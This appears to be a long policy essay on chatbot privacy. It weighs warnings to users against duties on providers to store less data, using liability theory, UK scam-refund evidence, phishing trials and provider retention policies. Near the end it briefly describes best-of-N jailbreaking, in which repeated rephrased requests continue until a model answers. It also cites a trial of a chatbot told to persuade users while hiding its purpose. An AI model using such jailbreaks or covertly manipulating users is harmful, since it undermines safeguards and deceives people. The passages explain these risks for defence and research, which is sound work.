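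Traditional American product liability law, as a Cato Institute article describes it, made people bear the whole loss if they deliberately took a known risk, or even an "open and obvious" one. Doreen chose to upload the letter, but she hardly chose what the provider did with it afterwards.

Other scholars cared more about who could absorb a loss. The legal realists, who judged laws by their practical effects, thought it better for many people to bear a little of a loss than for one victim to bear it all. A provider with a million users could cover Doreen's $5,000 by charging each of them half a cent. Posner objects that such a payment only transfers money and saves none. That is true, but it would spare Doreen a loss that could ruin her year without hurting the users who pay for it.

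Under theories of enterprise liability, it is fair that those who benefit from a risky activity should share the cost of the accidents it inevitably causes. Chatbot users benefit as well as providers, and many users pay nothing, so this argument supports collecting the cost from everyone through the provider more than punishing the provider. People often take it instead as a reason to make the company pay because it profits.

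Coleman's deeper objection is that Calabresi counted accidents as costs when he could have started from wrongs or violations of rights. Someone who thinks the provider wronged Doreen by keeping a number it had no use for will want it to pay even if she could have covered the number in two seconds. Coleman once separated a victim's claim to repair from anyone's duty to provide it, though he now thinks this did more harm than good. On his earlier view, Doreen could deserve compensation without the provider owing it, since a public fund might pay. New Zealand has replaced lawsuits with a public scheme for a broad range of ordinary accidents.

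### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot has a million users who together type in 200,000 identifiers a year, and one in 100 of these leads to a fraud that does $5,000 of harm. If nobody takes precautions, the harm comes to $10 million a year.

Suppose that every user spends two minutes a month checking messages for identifiers. That takes 400,000 hours a year, or $6 million if an hour is worth $15. If the checking prevents half the harm, $5 million of harm remains and the total is $11 million, which is more than the $10 million cost of doing nothing. A filter that costs the company $2 million a year and prevents 80% of the harm brings the total down to $4 million, so the company is the cheapest cost avoider.

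The answer is the opposite for a smaller service with 100,000 users if the filter still costs $2 million and each user needs only 15 seconds a month because they check only documents.

| Invented case | Nobody acts | Users check | Company filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 users, 2 minutes a month | $10 million | $11 million | $4 million |
| 100,000 users, 2 minutes a month | $1 million | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |
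| 100,000 users, 15 seconds a month | $1 million | $0.575 million | $2.2 million |

Users' time and the expected harm both grow with the number of users, but in this example the cost of the filter does not. With 15-second checks, the filter becomes cheaper than checking at about 533,000 users. For a service the size of ChatGPT, the filter would cost almost nothing per person, and its mistakes would matter more. If it blocked harmless numbers and each user spent more than about 75 seconds a month correcting this, quick checking would be cheaper again.

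The outcome therefore depends on the number of users, the time that checking and false alarms take, the share of harm that each method prevents, and the amount of harm, for which nobody has a good figure. If only one identifier in 1,000 led to a fraud, harm at the million-user service would total $1 million a year, and neither precaution would be worth its cost.

The company may not build the filter even where it is clearly cheaper for society, because the company would pay the $2 million and other people would enjoy most of the $8 million saving. If the company had to pay for the frauds, it would bear both parts of the sum x + p(x)h and would want to keep the total down. This is the main economic reason for moving a loss onto the party that should be taking precautions, and Britain has tried this with payment fraud.

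### Payment fraud in Britain

In an *authorised push payment* scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. The victim orders the payment, much as Doreen uploads her own letter. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Firms that had joined a voluntary code returned 68% of their customers' losses that year, while firms outside it returned 17%, excluding one bank that ran its own refund guarantee.

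Since 7 October 2024, refunds have been compulsory. The victim's payment firm must normally pay within five business days, and the firm that received the money covers half. The paying firm may deduct up to £100 and does not have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Customers should still heed warnings from their payment firm or the police, report a scam promptly and within 13 months, answer reasonable requests for information, and agree to a police report. But the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) lets a firm refuse a refund on these grounds only if it can prove *gross negligence*, a much worse failing than ordinary carelessness. The firm cannot refuse if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially weakened their ability to protect themselves. The rule thus splits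 the three burdens: customers and firms both take precautions, firms bear most of the loss, and the victim's own firm has to prove any gross negligence. The consumer group Which? asked the regulator to spell out the burden of proof in its main direction to firms.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which covers the rule's first year. The value of scams over Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all losses, including losses outside the rule. The rule reached every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. But the drop was steepest where the incentive had changed most. Receiving firms had generally paid nothing before. The five that had taken in the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by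 between 52% and 94%, while the five that had taken in the least cut it by at most 23%. Unusually high rates tend to fall somewhat on their own, though probably not by that much.

The rule cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud controls and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Scams involving payments abroad also grew by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that growth, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the rest, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

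In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance, the banks' trade body, accepts that victims are better off but maintains that refunds are not stopping the fraud. By its count, losses from these scams rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026) and another 22% in the first half of 2026 (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026). UK Finance includes payments abroad and by larger companies, and it dates a scam by when the firm closed the claim. Frontier Economics attributes the 2025 rise largely to old investment scams that victims had been slow to report.

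That explanation works less well for 2026, when most new claims must concern payments made under the rule. The regulator's narrower count of covered claims has been roughly steady, although the amount refunded in the first quarter of 2026 was the highest so far. The rule probably cut fraud in its first year, but it is less clear that the reduction has lasted.

### Moral hazard

*Moral hazard* is the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Many payment firms objected to the British plan on these grounds, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). They argued that customers would have too little reason to be careful if they could lose their refund only through gross negligence. The regulator included the £100 deduction and the maximum refund partly "to try and limit moral hazard", according to its slides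 for firms, *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 1* (2024).

Calabresi believed that compulsory compensation for injured workers had greatly reduced workplace accidents, but Posner cites later research suggesting that it may have made workers less careful and increased injuries.

So far the British data contain little sign that refunds make customers careless. In the first 18 months, firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the share has lately fallen (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). This is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier Economics that the caution standard is hard to use even against customers they consider careless. Victims who had received refunds felt more vigilant afterwards, according to a survey described in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, but people are not reliable judges of their own caution. Perhaps most importantly,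 only 24% of consumers knew in January 2025 that the refund rule existed. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so a proper test will have to wait until most of them know about it.

Companies can also be careless when others bear the losses. Receiving firms improved most after they became liable for half of each refund. A chatbot provider that pays nothing when its logs leak is in much the same position as those firms were before the change. Users may have little caution to lose if they are compensated. The students who passed on planted Social Security numbers did so while concentrating on their tasks, not because they expected compensation.

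### How far the comparison goes

In both cases a company stands between a person and a criminal, sees far more transactions than any customer does, and can build one safeguard for everybody. The British rule refunds victims who gave the payment order themselves, which shows that a government can respect people's choices without making them bear every consequence. It also offers a way to divide a loss between two companies, such as an app that passes on messages and the company whose model answers them.

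Online platforms don't contribute to scam refunds, even though 69% of the scams by number began there, according to figures that Frontier Economics cites. A rule that covered only chatbot providers might similarly miss the advertising trackers on their pages.

The harder differences concern the harm itself. A scam victim loses an exact sum, so the firm knows what to refund. The fraudulent loan in Doreen's name also has an exact amount, but nobody can say how much money would compensate a user whose chat about suicide or HIV became public, so a maximum of £85,000 and a deduction of £100 are of little use there.

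A payment also leaves a record at both ends, but a leaked number, unlike HD Moore's single-use fake passwords, has nothing to show where it came from. Doreen's number is probably in dozens of databases. If she has to prove which one leaked, she will almost always lose, and if the provider has to prove that it was not the source, it may end up paying for other companies' failures. The problem gets worse with time, because a thief can use a Social Security number long after a 13-month deadline has passed.

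A refund can't undo the exposure either, because strangers can't unlearn a diagnosis. Frontier Economics notes that even in payment fraud, victims' shame and distress do not disappear when the money comes back.

A law that compensated users only for losses they could prove would therefore put much less pressure on chatbot providers than the British rule puts on payment firms. To get a similar effect, lawmakers would have to set the payment amount in advance and tie it to something a court can establish, such as the exposure of the logs.

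## The argument for warning users

On 9 November 2026 the Division of Consumer Protection in New York's Department of State warned residents not to give AI chatbots their names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security or financial account numbers, login details, legal papers, diagnoses or lab results. The state's acting chief information officer, Jenson Jacob, added driver's licences, passports, PINs and credit card details to the list. The officials also recommended checking each service's privacy settings, according to the local news report *New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots* (2026).

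Other governments give similar advice. On 27 May the French data protection authority, CNIL, and its South Korean counterpart, the PIPC, released a joint poster on protecting personal data before, during and after using generative AI. The two authorities will promote it in middle and high schools and on social media, according to CNIL's announcement, *Generative AI and privacy* (2026). The Canadian government's *Why you should never give your personal information to AI*, published by Get Cyber Safe, tells people to withhold their social insurance number, financial information and account credentials. It accepts that a company's customer service chatbot may need an account or order number. But it also advises people to avoid sharing "images and information" with generative AI services, which is impossible for anyone who uses them.

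Doreen could have found such a warning in her own state. The Ohio Attorney General's *Consumer Advocate* advises people not to type names, addresses or account numbers into AI tools.

The case for relying on advice like this has five premises:

1. Only the user can stop data before it leaves the device.
2. Warnings are cheap and fast, and they work for every provider, including foreign ones that regulators cannot reach.
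3. Users can recognise what is sensitive.
4. Warnings change what people type.
5. Adults should decide for themselves what to share.

If all five claims are true, governments should protect sensitive data mainly by warning people. The argument depends most on whether users can recognise sensitive data and whether warnings change their behaviour, because even a cheap warning protects nobody if people can't or don't follow it.

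### Stopping data before it leaves the device

The best thing about asking users to cover sensitive details is that they don't have to trust anyone. If Doreen covers her Social Security number before she scans the letter, no court can order the provider to hand it over and no thief can copy it from the provider's logs. Limits on retention apply only once the provider has the number, and they depend on the provider keeping its promises. Providers sometimes can't, as the court order against OpenAI and the theft of HD Moore's fake passwords showed.

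But companies can also keep sensitive data out of chatbots. In the experiment with ten computer science students, Hadi Nezhad and colleagues ran their detector inside each student's browser. It checked each message after the student pressed "send" and before anything went to OpenAI's model. A provider writes the code for its web page and app, so it could build in a similar check.

Software can't tell what a particular person wants to keep private, though. One patient may blog publicly about her cancer while another hides the same diagnosis from her employer. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues point out that developers struggle to allow for such differences once data has left the device. Their panel looked for names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers, and deliberately ignored details about health and money. So the premise is false for identifiers, which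 software can recognise by their form, and closer to true for everything else.

### Cost and reach

Warnings are cheap and quick to publish. CNIL and the PIPC produced their poster in three languages and allow other data protection authorities to translate it. A consumer agency can publish an alert the week it learns of a leak, whereas British payment firms did not have to start refunding scam victims until October 2024, the year after the regulator set out how much care customers must take.

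Warnings can also protect users from foreign or criminal providers that regulators struggle to reach. Get Cyber Safe warns that criminals set up fake AI websites, apps and browser extensions, sometimes at an address that differs from the real one by a single typo. These criminals will ignore laws on data retention. Such laws are also hard to enforce, though less so, against a small app whose owner has no office in the user's country. Users who never type a password into any chatbot avoid giving it to any of these operators.

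Reaching users is harder. In February 2026 about half of American adults used AI chatbots, and 24% used them daily, according to the Pew Research Center survey that the New York report cites. Most chatbot users will never read a consumer agency's press release. Providers could show a warning to every user, but few do so plainly. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that only Gemini displays a prominent and candid warning where people type.

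Following warnings also takes time. Officials often tell people to check a service's terms and settings as well as to watch what they type. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor (2008) estimated that a typical American internet user would need roughly 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. Chatbot users would need less time, because most people use only one or two chatbots, and the average chatbot policy of 3,346 words takes 13 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But the Stanford researchers needed 28 documents to work out what six companies did, nearly five per company. If each was as long as the average policy, a user would need about an hour per company, and would have to start again whenever the terms changed.

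In interviews with people who used general chatbots for mental health, many participants advised others to read privacy policies but seldom did so themselves, according to *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025). Half of them had not changed basic privacy settings, in some cases even ones they said would make them more comfortable.

### Recognising what is sensitive

Nearly everyone knows that a Social Security number is sensitive. The computer science students who passed on planted numbers must have known this too, but the numbers were buried in long documents. Users can learn from a list of forbidden items what counts as sensitive, but not how to notice it in a document.

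Users also often underestimate the consequences of sharing data, and some think a company protects their privacy simply because it has a privacy policy, according to earlier research summarised in *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026).

Contextual facts are much harder to judge because of *inference*, which means working out a fact about a person from text that does not state it. A remark about a favourite restaurant can reveal a city, and workplace jargon can reveal a job. In the main experiment of *Beyond PII*, Synthia Wang and colleagues showed 240 American adults short texts, each of which let a language model infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth. The participants did only a little better than chance at judging which attributes a model could infer.

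Wang and colleagues then told participants the answer and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. This worked in 28% of cases. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective method because the same clue usually remains in different words. Making a detail more general or ambiguous worked better. The texts were artificial online comments, so people might do better with their own messages, where they know the facts they want to hide. They would probably be worse at noticing the problem, because outside a study nobody points out which fact their text gives away.

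The Ohio officials mention that AI platforms may infer personal details from a user's questions, but their advice to leave out names and account numbers does not prevent this.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

Researchers could test privacy warnings directly by showing one to randomly chosen chatbot users and comparing how much personal data they typed with how much other users typed. The closest experiments with AI measure something slightly different.

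Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, ran a preregistered experiment with 610 people in a simulated online shop. Each person could take a standard basket of products or let an AI assistant choose one using their personal data. The assistant's basket was worth more, but the data might leak to a pricing algorithm that would later use it to charge them more. A comparison group faced the same chance of an equally large surcharge, decided by a lottery unrelated to privacy. When people knew that the chance was 30%, about half of each group used the assistant, so the possibility of a leak deterred them no more than the cost alone. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, significantly fewer people used the assistant in the leak group than in the lottery group.

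Official warnings are similarly vague, because nobody knows how likely a leak is. The experiment suggests they could have some effect, but perhaps the wrong one. Officials want people to keep using the chatbot but leave out sensitive data. The experiment didn't test whether a warning achieves that, because participants could only use the assistant or refuse it.

A trial of a different kind of notice gives reason to doubt that general privacy warnings work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot instructed to change their opinions. A general notice made no measurable difference to how much the chatbot persuaded them, and the trial ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points. A notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, did reduce persuasion. If privacy warnings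 work the same way, which is a guess, "be careful what you share" will do less than "our staff may read this chat".

Prompts that appear as people are about to share something have a better record. Researchers who tried them on Facebook concluded that they could help "some people avoid unintended disclosures", according to *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025). In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that using a notice panel had made them think more about privacy or take more care. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". The participants said this soon after the study, and the researchers did not track their behaviour afterwards.

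The best evidence on whether training makes people careful for long comes from studies of *phishing*, in which criminals send emails posing as a trusted source. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups, which saw different pages after a click. The last column below is a simple average of the click rates for the ten emails.

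| What employees saw after clicking | Average click rate |
|---|---|
| An error page with no training | 13.8% |
| General written tips | 12.2% |
| A general question-and-answer exercise | 11.9% |
| Written tips about the email they had clicked | 12.0% |
| An exercise about the email they had clicked | 12.1% |

Training cut the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about an eighth. The difference is statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once. The mandatory annual security course seemed to make no difference, since people who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

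One reason is that few employees studied the training. More than half of visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed the training in fewer than 24% of cases. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish exercises may already be more careful. The training also reaches only employees who have already made the mistake, typically about a tenth of staff each month.

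The result fits other large trials. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month experiment at another company, in which half of the participants saw a training page if they clicked on a dangerous email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more such emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. Ho and colleagues also review many earlier studies that found benefits, but most took place in laboratories or had no untrained group for comparison. Some measured quiz scores, and those gains typically disappeared within five months.

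*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up study at a partner company, found that training could help a little, but only because it reminded people of the threat. The content of the lessons did not seem to matter. This suggests that chatbot users would benefit more from a short reminder they see often than from a yearly campaign.

A chatbot warning should be easier to follow than a phishing warning, because a phishing email is a deliberate trick, while the number on Doreen's letter is in plain sight. But the hospital's employees gained nothing by clicking, whereas people who type personal details into a chatbot usually get something in return. The conversation can also distract them. Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* reports that back-and-forth exchanges with an app lowered people's concern about privacy, although the researchers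 had expected the opposite.

A warning that prevents only a little fraud can still be worthwhile if it costs little to publish and takes users little time to follow. In the invented service with a million users and $10 million of fraud a year, careful checking prevented half the harm. If a warning prevented only an eighth, as the hospital's training did, it would still save $1.25 million a year, far more than a web page costs to publish. But if an hour of a user's time is worth $15, the saving disappears once the average user spends more than five minutes a year reading and following the warning. A short, specific warning can take less time than that, unlike advice to review every provider's policy regularly.

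### Leaving the choice to adults

Even a warning that changes nobody's behaviour might be the right policy if people are entitled to take their own risks. Doreen might know exactly what could happen to her letter and upload it anyway, because she is frightened of the tax office and it is eleven at night. No official knows how badly she needs the answer. Unlike a filter that refused her letter, a warning lets her decide.

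This is a serious argument against blocking what people type, but a much weaker one for leaving providers unregulated, because Doreen chose only to get help with the letter. The teacher who typed a student's mark into a chatbot was making a decision about someone else's data.

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, criticised the wider idea that people can protect themselves if the law gives them information and a choice. He called this *privacy self-management*. Many people don't read or understand the information, but Solove thought that even well-informed people would fail, because too many organisations hold their data for anyone to deal with each one. The harm often comes from combining facts that were harmless when people disclosed them, perhaps years apart, so nobody can weigh the risk at the time.

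This argument applies only partly to chatbots. A person can manage two chatbot accounts more easily than the hundreds of websites that worried Solove. But the problem of combined data is at least as bad, since one chat history may include a person's job, street and prescription, as well as a quarrel with a sister.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that people who say they value privacy but give their data away are behaving as one would expect of people who lack information about the risks. He rejects the claim, sometimes made by defenders of self-management, that such people must not value privacy much. Part of his remedy is better information, which he wants regulation to make companies supply. The interviewees who had never switched on the privacy settings they wanted are a small example of how little behaviour can reveal about preferences.

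Solove recognised that laws that protect people regardless of what they agree to can take away choices they have good reasons to make, and he offered no easy solution. This is a problem for a ban on uploading medical records, but less of one for a rule about what happens to the records afterwards, because few users have a reason to want a copy of their blood test in a company's logs.

Drawing on the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that it is unfair for companies to design a product that invites people to confide in it and then treat a warning not to as enough. That risks making users responsible for what the design encouraged.

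### The blood test

Strictly following the New York advice would make chatbots useless for some of the things people most want from them. Suppose a 75-year-old woman wants to know whether her blood test result is bad. It shows 1.2 milligrams per decilitre of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove.

The answer depends on her age, sex and medical history. American laboratories commonly estimate kidney function with the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which combines the creatinine level with the patient's age and sex. It gives about 47 for her, and a figure below 60 that lasts for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. A man of 25 with the same creatinine level would get about 86, which is usually no cause for alarm. A chatbot would also need to know about any diagnosis or medicine that affects her kidneys.

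New York's list of information to keep out of chatbots includes laboratory results and diagnoses. A patient who follows it can ask what creatinine is but not what her own result means. She could wait for her doctor, if she has one, but many people use chatbots because they can't easily see a doctor. Most people in her position will probably ignore the advice, and they may then be less inclined to follow it for their Social Security numbers.

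Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study of chatbot privacy policies, gives more practical advice in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). She advises people to remove all personal information from medical files before uploading them, and to use temporary chats. If "personal information" means details that identify the patient, the woman can cover her name, address and record number, and give her age instead of her birth date. The file still includes her creatinine result, so the chatbot's answer is just as good.

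The list could be shorter still: Social Security and other government identity numbers, card and account numbers, PINs and passwords. People could remember a list that short, and it covers the items a thief can use most directly. A chatbot almost never needs any of these to answer a question, so leaving them out takes the user a few seconds. Users would also seldom have to do it. Going by the Rutgers histories, only about 1.3% of messages contain an identifier or a credential. For a donor with 427 messages, that is around six, or somewhat more given the undercount.

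None of the trials compared a short list with a long one, so the claim that people would follow a short one more often rests on common sense. The short list also leaves out names and birth dates, which help an impostor when combined with other details. Adding "and anything else the answer doesn't depend on" would cover them, but users would then have to judge every message, which the students with long documents failed to do.

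A short list also does little for people whose question is itself sensitive. The woman's provider can still link the result to her through her account if she covers her name. Even if the people who asked Chat & Ask AI about suicide had left out every number and password, the stranger who opened the database could still have read what they wrote.

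## The argument for requiring companies not to store sensitive data

The stranger could read those messages because Codeway had kept them. If the company hadn't stored any messages, its badly configured database would not have exposed them, however much people had confided to the app. That is the simplest reason for putting the duty on providers. People who agree may still want very different rules, though, because "not storing" can mean at least five things.

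### From never logging to not advertising

To *log* a message is to write it to a lasting record. The strictest rule would forbid this, so the provider's computers would hold Doreen's letter in working memory while the model composed an answer, then discard it. A looser rule would allow a log once software had removed the identifiers. Another would let the provider log everything but require it to delete the log after a fixed time. The loosest rules would not restrict storage, and would only forbid the provider to train on chats or use them to choose advertisements.

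| Rule | What the provider holds the day after Doreen's upload | Something close to it today |
|---|---|---|
| Never log | Nothing | Zero Data Retention for approved OpenAI business customers |
| Filter, then log | The letter without her name, address and number | Microsoft removes such details before training, but stores the chat itself |
| Delete after a fixed time | The whole letter, until the deadline | Gemini's temporary chats (72 hours) |
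| Keep, but don't train | The whole letter | ChatGPT with training switched off |
| Keep, but don't advertise | The whole letter, which the provider may also train on | Gemini |

A ban on training or advertising would not have protected the people whose messages Codeway exposed. Such a ban does reduce other risks, since a model can't memorise Doreen's number if it never trained on it. But when a user switches off training, the company still stores just as much data that a thief could steal.

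If a person chats at a steady rate, the number of their chats a provider holds is proportional to how long it keeps each one. Someone who copies the stored chats once would therefore get about 18 times as many from a provider that deletes after 18 months as from one that deletes after 30 days, and more than 100 times as many as from one that deletes after 72 hours. A deletion deadline also limits what a court can order a company to produce. The 20 million chats that OpenAI had to produce went back to December 2022. If OpenAI had deleted every chat after 30 days, it would have deleted nearly all the chats from the first year of that period before the New York Times sued. A deadline does not protect against an intruder who stays in the system and reads messages as they arrive.

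### What four providers keep now

The periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Microsoft's help page for its chatbot, Copilot.

| Chatbot | Ordinary chats | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | A file saved to the user's Library stays until the user deletes it separately |
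| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that human reviewers have seen: up to three years, even if the user deletes them |
| Claude | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | De-identified copies, if the user allows training: up to five years. Chats flagged for breaking the rules: up to two years |
| Copilot | 18 months | Images shared through the Vision feature: only until the session ends |

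When Anthropic's software flags a chat, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and its safety score for up to seven. It could therefore hold a judgement about the user for five years after deleting the words that prompted it.

Microsoft's terms have also changed since the Stanford researchers found that Microsoft did not train on the contents of uploaded files. It now trains on uploaded images and files after taking steps to remove personal data, such as blurring faces. If a user's settings allow personalised advertisements, it can use Copilot conversations to choose them. Google does not use Gemini chats for advertisements and promises to tell users clearly if that changes.

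### Designs that store less, and whom they require users to trust

Temporary chats are the easiest to use. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, but they can draw on existing ones unless the user turns that off. The user also has to trust the company to delete its copy on time. After a court intervened in 2025, OpenAI preserved temporary chats as well as deleted ones, according to VentureBeat. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, compared with OpenAI's 30 days, but its staff may still review them for safety reasons.

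A *zero-retention contract* is stronger. When businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI normally keeps a log for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic also keeps such customers' data for 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. OpenAI can leave a customer's content out of the log if it approves that customer for Zero Data Retention. OpenAI still keeps some of these customers' data. Files saved with its file-storage feature stay until someone deletes them, and the company keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse because it has a legal duty to report them.

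Such a contract binds only the company that signs it. If Codeway had bought zero retention from every model company it used, its leak would have been just as bad, because the data leaked from Codeway's own copy. Doreen also can't buy such a contract. Zero Data Retention does not cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

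*On-device models* run on the user's own phone or computer, so a question never reaches a provider. The user still has to trust the maker of the device and keep the device safe. Small models can't do everything, so Apple handles lighter work on the device and sends harder requests to its servers. A user who wants complete privacy would have to accept weaker answers or know which requests leave the phone.

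*Sealed servers* try to give the user a large model without giving the operator the data. Before the phone sends anything, the server's hardware has to prove which software it is running, a step called *remote attestation*. The phone checks the proof and encrypts the message so that only that sealed environment can open it. The model answers inside, and the server then discards the message. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for its version:

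- Stateless computation: the server uses the data to answer and keeps none of it.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technology has to impose the limits, so that they don't rest on a policy.
- No privileged runtime access: staff have no override, even to repair a fault.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one person's requests.
- Verifiable transparency: outsiders can check that the servers run the published software.

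Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. In 2026 it began extending the system to Google's data centres, where it also keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in use.

Google describes a similar system in *Private AI Compute*. A security assessment quoted by The Hacker News (2025) found that it offers "a high level of protection from malicious insiders". Meta went further in May 2026 by offering consumers a chatbot mode of this kind. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Incognito Chat does not save conversations, and even Meta can't read them.

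Users of a sealed server have to trust the chip makers, the code, and whoever checks the code. For Meta's Incognito Chat, the check on the code has looked weak. Outsiders are meant to be able to follow changes to the system through public logs hosted by another company, Cloudflare. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that a security firm, Secorizon, examined 40 sections of those logs in May and found 30 still at their starting point and 10 not started. This means that users were relying on Meta's word more than the design intended, though TechRepublic points out that it does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

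### The premises

Written out, the argument for a duty on companies goes like this:

1. The company knows where the data goes, and the user does not.
2. The company sets the defaults.
3. The company profits from keeping the data, so it will not stop unless somebody makes it.
4. One change by the company protects every user.
5. Data that nobody keeps cannot leak.

Therefore the law should require companies not to store sensitive data.

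Companies know more than users about their own systems, but they may not know about intruders. The three providers that lost HD Moore's fake passwords were unaware of the thefts. If anything, this strengthens the argument, since a company that can't detect thefts should store less data that is worth stealing.

Companies control the defaults, and they also decide which choices to tie together. To stop people reviewing her chats for product improvement, a Gemini user has to turn off a setting called "Keep activity". Google then holds new chats for only 72 hours, so she also loses her history. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes doing this after seeing a warning and criticizes the "hidden cost". There is no technical need to tie the two together, since ChatGPT users can refuse training and keep their history.

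The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil-liberties group, takes a strong version of the view that the profit motive works against privacy. In testimony to the Maryland legislature, EPIC (2026) said that big technology companies "cannot be trusted to self-regulate". The record is more mixed. Meta and Apple advertise their sealed servers, so privacy can evidently sell. Business customers have also forced changes without any law. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Anthropic's best models when the company began to require 30 days of data retention for them in June 2026. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers, including large banks, on a way for them to hold the data themselves.

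Nobody negotiated terms like that for Doreen. Companies stored less data from customers who could read a contract and take their money elsewhere, while consumers, most of whom never read the policy, mostly got an opt-out. The premise therefore holds best for the people the rule would protect.

One change by a company can protect all its users, just as one mistake exposed every user of Chat & Ask AI. It can't protect them from other companies, such as those whose trackers are on the page. Thieves can also take data from a system that isn't supposed to keep it. Attackers used some of Moore's secrets even though he had marked the prompts for zero retention. Zero retention does prevent the theft of old chats.

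Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They show that companies can stop storing sensitive data and have their own reasons to stop, but not that storage does users and the public more harm than good. Nearly every objection is about that missing premise. Jennifer King's team at Stanford asks for something milder than a ban. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), the team wants a comprehensive federal privacy law, training only on the chats of users who opt in, and software that filters personal information out of chats by default.

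### Users want their history

Companies keep chats partly because people go back to them. Microsoft's example is a detailed trip itinerary that a traveller wants to find again. Under a strict ban, the company would have to delete the itinerary along with the passport number in it.

But users can keep a chat history that the company can't read. The provider could store it on the user's device, or store it in encrypted form and leave the key with the user. OpenAI is developing the second arrangement for business customers. Many people would lose the key, and their history with it. Letting users choose whether the company can read their history would answer the objection better than forcing either option on everybody.

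*The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that one child-safety bill would "freeze product design at enactment" and that its age checks would push companies to collect government IDs and biometric data from everyone. The objection to age checks is a good one, but it concerns rules that make companies identify their users, and a storage limit would reduce the damage those rules could do. The concern about freezing design is a reason to write a storage limit in terms of results, such as what the company may still hold after 30 days, and leave the method to engineers.

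### Abuse, crises and misuse

Anthropic's policy change on 9 June 2026 shows the conflict between deletion and safety most clearly. The company stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models and began keeping every business customer's messages and answers for at least 30 days. It already kept consumers' chats. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it made the change because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that the model will answer one, and each version may look harmless alone. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many sessions.

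Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios a similar example. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software, then ask in a later conversation what security tools can detect. A monitor with no record of the first conversation can't connect the two.

Anthropic expected to lose customers because of the rule and wrote that it posed "real risks to our business success", which makes it less likely that the rule was an excuse to hoard data. The company also says that it has never trained on business customers' data without permission.

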